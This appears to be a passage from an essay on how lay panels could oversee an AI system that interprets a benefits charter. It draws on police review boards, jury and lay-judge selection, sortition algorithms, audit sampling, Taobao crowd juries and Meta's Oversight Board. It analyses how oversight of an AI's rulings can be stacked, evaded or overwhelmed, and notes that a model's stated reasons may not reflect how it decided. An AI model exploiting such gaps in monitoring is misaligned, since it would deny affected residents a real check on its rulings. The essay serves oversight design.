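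That figure can be consistent with the board's 48% because the two count different things. One complaint can contain many allegations, and the board counts the whole complaint as substantiated if it upholds any of them. The 85% also fits poorly with the charge of bias, because a board determined to punish officers would presumably clear them less often. Albuquerque's results count somewhat against the charge too, as its independent investigators were no harsher than the police.

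The union also describes unfounded complaints as false, frivolous or fabricated, but the board uses "unfounded" to mean only that the events probably didn't happen as described. One man complained that officers had made him strip to his underwear. Video showed that he had taken off his shorts himself so that nobody would cut out the drawstring, which the officers had to remove before putting him in a cell. He may well have believed his own account.

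Still, the unions have a point about expertise. Footage can show that a driver reached behind the seat, but a reviewer who has never made a traffic stop may misjudge how dangerous that looked. Members with police experience can advise the board on this, but their advice is harder to check than a legal threshold. A panel of lay reviewers would have the same difficulty checking an AI interpreter's claims about what is normal in legal reasoning.

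### Boards that lost their powers

State legislatures have removed some boards' powers altogether. In 2023 Tennessee replaced investigative boards, including one that Nashville's voters had created in 2018, with committees that refer complaints to the police. In 2024 Florida barred cities and counties from running civilian boards that oversee investigations of police misconduct. Police chiefs and sheriffs in Florida may still create boards to review their policies, but they choose the members.

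A board can also keep its formal powers but lose its influence. A federal court monitored police reforms in Albuquerque for years. In the first full reporting period after the monitoring ended, the journalist Jesse Jones reports, the city's civilian agency found eight violations of police policy, and officials rejected all eight findings. Eight cases are too few to show that the end of monitoring caused the rejections, and officials may have had good reasons in some of them, but the agency had no way to make officials accept its findings.

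### What a panel over the AI interpreter would need

In New York in 2024, the police dismissed hundreds of cases without disputing the findings, so better reviewers would have made little difference. A panel reviewing an AI interpreter would need some binding power, even if it could not overturn rulings itself. Its objection could automatically reopen the ruling before an independent court, which would have to decide by a deadline. The operator should not gain from a missed deadline. For example, if the deadline passed, a widow whose benefit the interpreter had cut off would get it back until the court decided.

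The panel would also need a legal right to the operator's records, including the interpreter's exact instructions, the file it received and its other rulings on the same clause. Otherwise the panel might see that the fraudster lost his benefit after a video call without learning that the interpreter had rejected the same kind of call in a hundred other cases.

The machine's written reasons are not a substitute for these records, because they may not be what produced its ruling. They are more like an officer's account of a stop than the camera footage. Unlike a police board, though, a panel could have the same model decide the case again with the widow in place of the fraudster, and see whether its reading of the clause changes. That works only if the operator has to preserve the version of the model that made the ruling and let outsiders run it.

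## Who chooses the panel

A panel with binding powers and full access to the records is still a poor check if the operator of the AI interpreter picks its members. Suppose residents disagree about whether a video call can count as a hearing "in person", and the operator wants the answer to be yes. It can get that answer by giving most of the seats to people who already agree, without bribing anyone or hiding a document.

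### How a tilted pool becomes a majority

Take a panel of seven that decides by majority, and suppose 40% of the people in the pool would accept video hearings. If organizers draw the members at random, the chance that at least four of the seven accept them is the sum of the chances of exactly four, five, six and seven:

35 × 0.4⁴ × 0.6³ + 21 × 0.4⁵ × 0.6² + 7 × 0.4⁶ × 0.6 + 0.4⁷ = 0.194 + 0.077 + 0.017 + 0.002 = 0.29

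The 35, 21 and 7 are the numbers of ways to choose which four, five or six members are the supporters. If the operator raises its side's share of the pool to 60%, the same sum gives a 71% chance of a majority. The effect is greater on a larger panel. With 101 members, the same increase in share raises the chance of a majority from about 2% to about 98%.

People can read the same text differently enough that it matters who sits on the panel. At the rates Kahan and colleagues found in the dispute over water left in the desert, a panel of seven hierarchical individualists would convict the aid workers about 95% of the time, compared with about 54% for a panel of seven egalitarian communitarians.

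### Before anyone takes a seat

Selection starts with eligibility rules. Hungary, for example, admits lay judges only if they are at least 30 and under 70. An operator could exclude everyone with an open benefits claim on conflict-of-interest grounds. This seemingly neutral rule would remove many of the people who know what a hearing by video is like.

Next, someone decides whom to invite. Some American states used to rely on "key men", prominent citizens who recommended suitable jurors. In Germany, municipalities hold the population registers, so organizers of national assemblies first choose which towns to contact, and people in the other towns are never invited. *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) tries to make the choice of towns fairer.

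People then decide whether to accept the invitation, which can skew the pool even if no one cheats. If organizers write to 5,000 supporters and 5,000 opponents of video hearings, and 6% of the supporters accept but only 4% of the opponents do, the pool will have 300 supporters and 200 opponents, so supporters again make up 60% of it.

These steps can produce a panel that differs greatly from the population, as in Hungary, where civil organizations nominate lay judges and local councils choose among them. Badó's *Hungarian Mixed Court Without Representativity. An Empirical Research* describes the 348 lay judges who answered a survey that the national court office cut short. Of these, 72.5% were 60 or older, 71% were women, and 64% had a degree, compared with about 20% of Hungarians over 15. Only two said they were Roma. Four or five would be expected from the Roma share of the population at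 those ages, but a gap that small could be chance. The age skew among all lay judges may also be smaller than in the survey, because retired people have more time for questionnaires.

Most lay and professional judges in the survey wanted the courts to choose instead. Badó expects this would distort the membership further, because research from the 1960s found that courts added their own bias when they assigned lay judges to cases.

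### Lay judges nominated by political parties

Soviet workplaces elected lay assessors under Communist Party supervision. In Sweden, competing parties nominate lay judges in proportion to their local strength. A criminal panel there has one professional judge and three of these party nominees, with equal votes.

*Politics in the Courtroom* (Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson, 2015) examines 956 cases of violence and threats at the Gothenburg District Court. The court scheduled lay judges long before anyone knew which cases would come up, so defendants faced different parties' nominees almost at random. When one of the three lay judges came from the Sweden Democrats, a nationalist party opposed to immigration, the conviction rate for defendants with Arabic-sounding names was 17 percentage points higher. When one came from the Left Party, which calls itself feminist, the conviction rate in cases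 with a female victim was 14 points higher.

The first figure probably depends on very few people. A Sweden Democrat sat in 9% of the 1,152 defendants' cases, and 22% of defendants had Arabic-sounding names, so only about 23 defendants would have had both an Arabic-sounding name and a Sweden Democrat on the panel. The study also can't show which verdicts were right. Left Party members, for example, may have been correcting their colleagues' leniency toward men who hurt women.

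Members of the two parties pulled more centrist colleagues toward their own positions, and some colleagues seem to have changed votes that could no longer affect the outcome so that the panel would be unanimous. Only 8% of the cases had a recorded dissent, so looking only for open disagreement would have missed most of this.

Gothenburg's court assigned lay judges to cases by lot, but political bias remained because the parties had already chosen the judges in the pool. A lottery at the last stage only determines which defendants face which judges' biases.

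### Removing people

American lawyers can also shape a jury by removing people from it. A judge will dismiss a prospective juror who clearly can't be impartial, and in most states each side may then strike a limited number of others without giving a reason. Defenders of these peremptory challenges say the strikes let lawyers act on well-founded suspicions of bias they can't prove.

Peremptory strikes, which remove prospective jurors without a stated reason, make it easy to exclude a race. When Kentucky tried James Batson, a Black man, for burglary, the prosecutor struck all four Black people among the prospective jurors, and an all-white jury convicted him. In *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors may not strike jurors because of their race. If the strikes appear to be based on race, the prosecutor has to give a neutral reason, and the judge decides whether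 it is genuine.

Lawyers can easily find race-neutral reasons for striking jurors. In 1995 the Supreme Court let a prosecutor strike a Black man for his long hair and beard, and said that the reason need not even be plausible when a lawyer first offers it. Mississippi prosecutors struck 41 of 42 Black prospective jurors over six trials of Curtis Flowers for the same murders. The Court threw out his last conviction in 2019. Arizona abolished peremptory challenges in 2022.

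The effect of a jury's racial makeup is hard to measure because lawyers strike potential jurors with the case in mind. *The Impact of Jury Race in Criminal Trials* (Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson, 2010) therefore compares felony trials in two Florida counties by the jury pool called for each, since the pools' racial makeup varied randomly from day to day. Juries from all-white pools convicted Black defendants 16 percentage points more often than white defendants. When the pool had at least one Black member, the gap disappeared. That person often won't have ended up on the jury, but a lawyer who uses a strike on one person has fewer left for others, which may explain part of the effect.

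Being able to strike panelists helps an operator nearly as much as controlling the pool. Suppose organizers draw ten people from a pool in which 40% support video hearings, and the operator may strike three. If the operator can identify its opponents, it gets a majority of the remaining seven whenever at least four of the ten support the hearings. That happens 62% of the time, compared with 29% if seven people are drawn without strikes. Giving the operator's critics the same number of strikes would undo most of this advantage.

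A court can remove a lay member less visibly than by a strike, as the court in Shaanxi did when it called an inconvenient assessor less often. Members of citizens' assemblies also drop out, and *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025) addresses this problem. If the operator picks the replacements, it gets a second chance to choose the panel, so organizers should draw the substitutes in the original lottery.

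### Choosing by lot

The Athenians picked each day's jurors with a machine called the *kleroterion*, a stone slab with columns of slots. Every volunteer had a ticket with his name and a letter, and an attendant put the tickets into the column for their letter. An official then released black and white dice from a tube, one for each row. Everyone in a row served if its die was white and went home if it was black. According to the *Constitution of the Athenians*, a treatise from Aristotle's school, the Athenians also chose the attendant by lot, so that the same man couldn't insert the tickets every day and cheat.

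Organizers of a modern lottery have to correct for the people who turn down the invitation, so they set quotas, such as 19 to 21 women on a panel of 40. These quotas make it impossible to give every volunteer exactly the same chance. Suppose 80 of 100 volunteers are graduates, and a panel of ten must have five graduates and five others. Each graduate then has a 6% chance of a seat, and everyone else has a 25% chance.

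Older selection software filled seats one at a time in a way meant to meet the quotas, but it gave little control over each volunteer's chance of being chosen. Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021), in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies*, replaced it with a method that chooses among whole panels. The software builds a set of panels that meet the quotas and assigns each a probability, making the lowest chance of any volunteer as high as possible. It keeps adding the panel that would most improve the result until no panel would help, then draws one panel at random according to those probabilities.

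Leximin is an algorithm for choosing members of an assembly from a pool of volunteers. In one assembly, 1,727 people volunteered for 110 seats, so their average chance of selection was 6.4%. The older software gave some of them a chance of 0.03% or less, while Leximin gave everyone at least 2.6%.

The organizers still choose the quotas, and a panel can be lopsided even if it meets all of them. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020) points out that quotas for women and for young people don't guarantee any number of young women. Those quotas also wouldn't guarantee a member who has ever claimed a benefit. An operator shouldn't choose the quotas alone, and *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies* (2026) suggests one way to involve citizens, by studying the traits they want a panel to reflect.

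### Lying to get a seat

Volunteers usually report their own traits, so when there are quotas, some can improve their chance of a seat by lying. In the example with 80 graduates, a graduate who claims to have no degree raises that chance from about 6% to about 24%.

Flanigan, Liang and colleagues (2024) found in *Manipulation-Robust Selection of Citizens’ Assemblies* that leximin is highly open to this kind of manipulation. It raises the lowest chances of selection without limiting the highest, so a volunteer who guesses which rare traits the quotas need, and claims them, can become almost certain of a seat. An algorithm that only limits the highest chance often leaves many volunteers with no chance at all.

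Baharav and Flanigan (2024), in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, propose a compromise called Goldilocks. In its main version, the software makes this sum as small as possible:

highest chance ÷ average chance + average chance ÷ lowest chance

The sum is 2 if everyone has the same chance, and it grows if anyone's chance is far above or below the average. In seven of nine real datasets, Goldilocks kept both the highest and the lowest chance within 10% of the best that any algorithm could achieve. But in four of the nine, the quotas were so tight that at least one volunteer was certain of a seat under any algorithm.

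People who run these lotteries told Baharav and Flanigan that liars mostly act alone and tend to claim to belong to marginalized groups, especially where nobody can easily check. A panel overseeing an AI interpreter would give liars a stronger motive to organize. If it reserved three seats for people who distrust the machine, the operator's supporters could pose as skeptics to take those seats. Quotas are safer on traits that organizers can verify, such as age and address. A large pool also helps, because under an algorithm like Goldilocks, people gain less by lying as the number of volunteers grows.

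### Testing for competence

Some people who volunteer to check a ruling won't understand the clause, and a test like the one in Ghosh's plan for a Citizens' Court could screen them out. The case for screening is that reviewers who misunderstand the question add only noise to the panel's judgment of fidelity, or vote on sympathy because they have no other basis for deciding. The judges in the Hungarian survey would probably agree. When asked for the three most important considerations in choosing lay judges, both groups favored life experience, useful knowledge and independent thinking, and only one of their nearly 1,300 choices was for drawing lots.

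The case against screening is that whoever writes the test can choose the panel. Southern states in the US once made people interpret a section of the state constitution before they could register to vote, and left the grading to local registrars. In 1966, the Supreme Court described how one Mississippi registrar asked Black applicants about the interest rate on an obscure school fund, and another rejected six Black applicants with university degrees. It also described a white applicant in Louisiana who passed by writing "FRDUM FOOF SPETGH".

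An operator could bias the test more subtly by including a question whose "correct" answer is that a video hearing takes place in person. Even a test written in good faith can skew the pool. If former claimants and other residents volunteer in equal numbers, but 60% of the claimants pass compared with 80% of the others, the claimants' chance of holding a majority of seven seats falls from 50% to 35%.

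Nobody seems to have measured whether such a test makes a panel better at recognizing faithful rulings. Pryor's experiments give some reason for doubt, since in one of them the better-informed participants were the ones who followed their preferences. To find out, organizers could test every member, seat them all regardless of score, and later compare how the high and low scorers voted on rulings with a known answer. If the low scorers did much worse, an independent body could start screening members, applying quotas after the test so that no group lost its seats.

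### When the operator runs the draw

An operator that runs the lottery in private can repeat the draw until it gets a panel it favors. If each draw has a 29% chance of producing such a panel, five secret attempts give the operator an 82% chance of getting at least one. *Verifiable Randomness for Blockchain-Based Lottery Systems* (2026) describes a similar danger, that a lottery administrator could predict the winning numbers. An AI interpreter could do more damage than most administrators, because it might use what volunteers had written online to estimate how each would vote.

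Organizers of citizens' assemblies already partly address this question by publishing a numbered list of, say, 1,000 possible panels, with codes in place of names, and drawing the winning number in public with a lottery machine. A volunteer who appears on 47 of the panels can see that they have a 4.7% chance of being chosen.

A list of panels can be stacked even if every volunteer has an equal chance of being chosen. Suppose half the volunteers support the operator. The operator could publish 875 panels with four supporters and three opponents, and 125 panels with seven opponents. Both sides would average 3.5 seats per panel, so every volunteer could appear equally often, but a randomly drawn panel would have an 87.5% chance of containing a majority of supporters.

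de Azevedo and Gölz (2026), in *Maximally Random Sortition*, remove this freedom by giving every panel that meets the quotas the same chance. The result is the same as drawing names at random, checking the quotas, and starting again until a panel passes. That would take far too long, so their algorithm counts the valid panels and uses the counts to draw one directly. It worked for 78 of 86 real selection problems, though it makes individual chances less equal than Leximin does.

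To rule out secret repeats of the draw, the organizers would have to publish the coded list of volunteers, the quotas and the numbered panels beforehand. The operator, a group representing claimants and a court could then each seal a number from 0 to 999 in an envelope. They would open the envelopes in public, add the numbers and use the last three digits of the sum to pick the panel. If even one of the three chose at random and kept the number secret until then, nobody could steer the result.

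The panel should also exist before anyone knows which rulings it will review, as in Gothenburg, where lay judges learn their case only when they arrive at the courthouse. An independent court should settle disputes over who is eligible. If the charter bars people with "a personal interest" from the panel, an AI interpreter that decides what those words mean could disqualify every resident who has appealed one of its rulings.

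## How many rulings lay panels can review

Even a fairly selected panel has limited time to review rulings, while an AI interpreter could issue a million a year. Courts face a milder version of this problem, and two countries have recently tried to solve it by using fewer lay people.

### Courts that cut lay participation to save time

France tries its most serious crimes in assize courts, where three professional judges normally sit with six jurors. In 2019 it began piloting courts with five professional judges and no jurors to try some of these crimes, mostly rapes, and in 2023 it extended them to almost the whole country. According to a parliamentary evaluation, *Rapport d’information sur l’évaluation de la création des cours criminelles départementales* (Bordes and Mazars, 2025), hearings in the pilot took 2 days on average instead of 3.5, and a day in court cost about €1,100 instead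 of €2,060.

The new courts saved hardly any judges' time, though. Their five judges sitting for 2 days use 10 judge-days, while an assize court's three judges sitting for 3.5 days use 10.5. France saved the jurors' 21 days. Assize trials may also be longer partly because those courts kept the gravest cases. *Que va changer la généralisation des cours criminelles départementales* counts 1,935 places on the bench for 387 cases, with retired or temporary judges filling a third of those places.

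The two kinds of court together issued 2,627 first-instance rulings in 2024, up from 2,082 in 2022, and the juryless courts issued 48% of them. But the backlog kept growing. Complaints of rape rose by 152% between 2017 and 2023, and courts now try as rape some cases they would once have downgraded to a lesser offense. The judges' union USM (2025) described the congestion as close to a point of no return. The union also told Bordes and Mazars that most judges on these courts have no time set aside to read the file before the hearing.

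French jurors now judge these crimes only on appeal from the juryless courts. Defendants or prosecutors appealed about 26% of those courts' decisions in 2024.

The reform remains contested. A law that the Constitutional Council upheld in July 2026 changes the composition of the juryless courts and lets them try repeat offenders, according to LCP's *Justice criminelle* (2026). That fall a parliamentary committee voted to return all rape trials to juries. On October 2 the National Assembly voted 55 to 20 to reverse this, though LCP's *Loi intégrale* (2026) notes an exception for crimes punishable by 20 years or more.

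England came close to a similar cut. In July 2025 a review by the retired judge Brian Leveson recommended that a judge and two magistrates, in effect a mixed tribunal, try many mid-level cases. The government went further and proposed trial by a judge alone. The Irish Times' *Britain scraps heavily criticised plans to curb jury trials after backlash* (2026) reports that this would have covered cases with a likely sentence of under three years. The government dropped the plan in October 2026, although the backlog of cases in the Crown Court, which holds jury trials, had reached a record of nearly 81,000. Almost a third of those cases had waited a year or longer.

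Some of the cuts survived. The Ministry of Justice's *Justice reforms to be rolled out faster* (2026) says that a judge alone will still be able to try long, technical fraud cases, that magistrates will be able to give longer sentences, and that courts rather than defendants will have the final say over where a case is heard. Most magistrates are lay people, so some cases would pass from twelve lay jurors to two or three lay magistrates. Parliament's Justice Committee welcomed the reversal but wanted proof that the magistrates' courts could cope (Scottish Legal News, *Westminster’s Justice Committee welcomes defeat of juryless trials*).

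Both countries were short of professionals' time as well as jurors' time, but an AI interpreter would not have this shortage. If a panel had to approve every ruling, it would cause nearly all of the delay and would probably face stronger pressure for abolition than juries ever have. The obvious alternative is for panels to review only a selection of rulings.

### What a random sample can find

Suppose that one ruling in 1,000 is unfaithful, and that a panel reviews rulings drawn at random. Each ruling has a 99.9% chance of being faithful, so the chance that a sample of n rulings contains at least one unfaithful ruling is:

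1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p = 0.001

This reaches 95% when n is 2,995. The total number of rulings barely matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so the same sample size would work for an interpreter that issues a million rulings a year or a hundred million.

Reviewers can miss an unfaithful ruling in their sample. If they miss half of the unfaithful rulings, only one ruling in 2,000 is both unfaithful and caught. With p = 0.0005, they would need to review 5,990 rulings to have a 95% chance of catching at least one unfaithful ruling.

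False alarms are a bigger problem. Suppose that the panel wrongly objects to 5% of faithful rulings, which is generous, since Recchia's participants went wrong about 18% of the time when the machine had been right. In the smaller sample, the results would look like this:

| | Rulings in the sample | Panel objects |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 2,992 | 150 |
| Unfaithful | 3 | 1 or 2 |

Only about 1% of the panel's objections would be right. Counting them wouldn't show how often the interpreter goes wrong either, because the number of false alarms would typically vary by about 12 from one sample to the next, enough to hide one or two real errors.

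A second panel could review the 150 or so rulings that the first one objected to, for about 5% more work. If the second panel were equally accurate and made its mistakes independently, about 9% of the objections it upheld would be right, though it would also dismiss half of the first panel's correct objections. Real panels would do worse, because two panels that both dislike the fraudster will tend to object to the same faithful ruling.

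The cost in people's time depends on how long a ruling takes. The table assumes panels of twelve who work six hours a day.

| Time per ruling | Person-days per ruling | For 2,995 rulings | For 5,990 rulings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half an hour | 1 | 2,995 | 5,990 |
| One hour | 2 | 5,990 | 11,980 |
| A full day | 12 | 35,940 | 71,880 |

An hour is more realistic than half an hour for a panel that votes both before and after reading two opposing briefs. Reviewing the larger sample would then take about 1,200 people serving ten days each, which even a small country could manage.

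No country could easily correct the mistakes this way. A million rulings would contain about 1,000 unfaithful ones, and a sample of 5,990 would catch about three of them. Reviewing all one million at an hour each would take 2 million person-days, or 200,000 people serving ten days a year. Rwanda's gacaca courts had more lay judges than that, but only as a temporary measure.

### Choosing which rulings to review

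A panel will find more mistakes per day if something else first picks out doubtful rulings for it to review. Each way of picking them misses different mistakes.

| Method | What it misses | Who could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Random audit | Most individual mistakes, and rare but grave ones | The operator, if it knows in advance which rulings the panel will see |
| Complaints | Mistakes that nobody notices or has the energy to challenge | Organized groups and agencies that can file many complaints |
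| Disagreement between AI systems | Mistakes that the systems share | The operator, by choosing a second system that resembles the first |
| Review of general rules | Mistakes in applying a sound rule to a particular case | The operator, by writing a vague rule or not following it |

Organizers can protect a random audit fairly easily by drawing the sample only after the interpreter has issued its rulings. The other methods are harder to protect.

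Complaints draw on knowledge that only the complainants have. The widow knows that no official ever heard her in person, even if the file records a hearing. But people complain about results they dislike, so many complaints will concern faithful rulings, and a ruling that wrongly favors a resident will reach the panel only if the agency objects. Reviewing only the rulings that draw complaints may also leave the panel with too many cases. If people challenged rulings as often as they appeal the decisions of France's juryless courts, a million rulings would lead to about 260,000 complaints. AI assistants would make complaints easier to write, both for the widow and for anyone who wanted to overwhelm the panel.

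Comparing AI systems takes almost no human time. Suppose a second system checks a million rulings and disagrees with 20,000 of them, including 600 of the 1,000 that are unfaithful. Then 3% of the disputed rulings would be unfaithful, compared with 0.1% of all rulings. Reviewers who miss half of the unfaithful rulings they see would need to review 199 disputed rulings, rather than 5,990 random ones, for a 95% chance of catching at least one unfaithful ruling. In those 199, they would catch about three on average and raise about ten false alarms, a far better ratio than 150 false alarms to one or two catches.

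These numbers are invented, and a real second system could do much better or worse. The disputed rulings would be harder than average, because the systems would often disagree where a clause is open to interpretation. Reviewers would probably raise more false alarms on such clauses, and in some cases nobody could say what counts as a false alarm. The other 400 unfaithful rulings would never reach the panel. Using systems from several companies would help only to the extent that the companies trained them differently.

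When a panel reviews general rules, the interpreter states how it reads a clause before the panel looks at any case. One such rule might be that a video call counts as a hearing "in person" if the resident and the official can see and answer each other throughout. The rule doesn't describe a particular person, so sympathy is less likely to sway the panel. But the operator could publish this rule and then let the interpreter accept calls that kept freezing. Someone still has to check a sample of rulings against the rule. A second AI system could do much of that, since comparing a ruling with a precise rule takes less judgment than comparing it with the charter.

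### Juries of online shoppers

The Chinese company Alibaba has shown that lay people can decide many disputes if each dispute takes very little time. In 2012 its shopping site Taobao began letting volunteer users decide disputes between buyers and sellers, for example over whether a product matched its description. The volunteers read both sides' evidence online and vote without discussing it. Taobao first used panels of 31 and later cut them to 13, and a side needs the votes of a majority of the panel to win. Volunteers have decided more than a million cases.

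If 13 volunteers each spend five minutes on a case, the panel uses just over an hour of human time in total, while a panel of twelve that meets for an hour uses twelve hours.

Kwan, Yang and Zhang (2024), in *Crowd-Judging on Two-Sided Platforms*, used Taobao's records to test whether volunteers who are buyers or sellers favor their own group. Sellers were about 10% more likely than buyers to vote for the seller. The bias was stronger in close cases, but it fell by nearly 95% as a volunteer went from no experience to the median amount. In simulations, it changed the outcome of no more than 2% of cases. Enlarging the panels was an inefficient way to reduce its effect, as one would expect when many members share the same bias.

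For reviewing an AI interpreter's rulings, the effect of experience favors people who serve repeatedly over jurors who serve once. But the regulars may also be the most compliant reviewers, as in the Shaanxi court.

The Taobao results show that the volunteers were not very partisan, but the study could not test whether their decisions were right because it had no independent answer for each case. The questions were also mostly factual. Five minutes is enough for a shopper to tell whether a red dress looks like the picture, but it is little time to compare a ruling with a charter. Fast panels would best suit factual questions in the interpreter's work, such as whether a recorded call was too broken up for the resident to follow.

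### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, took the opposite approach by having a few people study a few cases closely. Its Oversight Board reviews Meta's decisions to remove posts or leave them up. The board's members include law professors, journalists and a former prime minister of Denmark, so it isn't a lay body. But it checks rulings that Meta makes in enormous numbers, often by machine, under written rules.

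According to the board's first annual report, users sent it more than a million appeals between October 2020 and December 2021, and it decided 20 cases, fewer than one for every 50,000 appeals. The board chooses its own cases and looks for difficult ones that could affect many users. Meta must carry out the board's decision on a post unless doing so would break the law, but it can decline the board's recommendations about general policy.

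The board also asked Meta to re-examine 130 cases the board was considering, and Meta concluded that its original decision had been wrong in 51 of them, or 39%. Because the board had picked out doubtful cases, this figure isn't an estimate of Meta's overall error rate. But it shows that a reviewer can get some mistakes corrected just by selecting a case, before anyone has argued it. An AI interpreter's operator could likewise be required to use a different model to rerun every ruling a panel selects, before the panel spends time on it.

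One of the board's first decisions changed how Meta handled many other posts. Instagram's automated system had removed a Brazilian user's post about breast cancer symptoms because the photos showed nipples, although Meta's rules allowed nudity for this purpose. The board overturned the removal and recommended that Meta improve how its system recognizes such posts. Meta made changes, and the board later reported that in one month of 2023 the system sent human reviewers about 2,500 posts that it would previously have removed.

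### Why one ruling can matter more than thousands

A mistake about what "in person" means affects everyone who has a hearing by video, unlike a mistake about the widow's file, which affects only her. Suppose 40,000 of the interpreter's million rulings each year depend on its reading of those words. A panel of twelve that spent five full days on that reading would use 60 person-days to check the basis of all those rulings.

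A random audit would address the same question much less efficiently. A sample of 2,995 rulings would include about 120 on video hearings, and reviewing them at an hour each would take 240 person-days. Different panels might also answer the question differently. The first ruling on video hearings would have only a 0.3% chance of being sampled, so thousands of residents might lose their benefits before any panel considered the question.

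Because the interpreter is a single model, it will probably read a clause the same way each time. Its first ruling on a new question therefore works as a precedent, even if the charter gives its rulings no such force. A panel should review that ruling before the interpreter applies the same reading to other people, and again whenever the reading changes.

The operator shouldn't decide which rulings raise a new question, because it could describe a new reading as a routine application of an old one. An outside auditor with access to all the rulings could look for sudden changes in outcomes. If the interpreter accepted 10% of video hearings in March and 90% in April, with no change in the hearings, its reading almost certainly changed.

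Suppose a government can recruit 600 people for ten days each, or 6,000 person-days. It could use half of that time to review 50 important readings, at 60 person-days each. The other half would cover 1,500 individual rulings at an hour each, perhaps 500 from complaints, 500 from disagreements between AI systems and 500 drawn at random. If one ruling in 1,000 is unfaithful, the random 500 would have a 39% chance of including at least one, rising to 95% if six in 1,000 are unfaithful. Random selection would also prevent the operator from being sure that any category of rulings would go unread.
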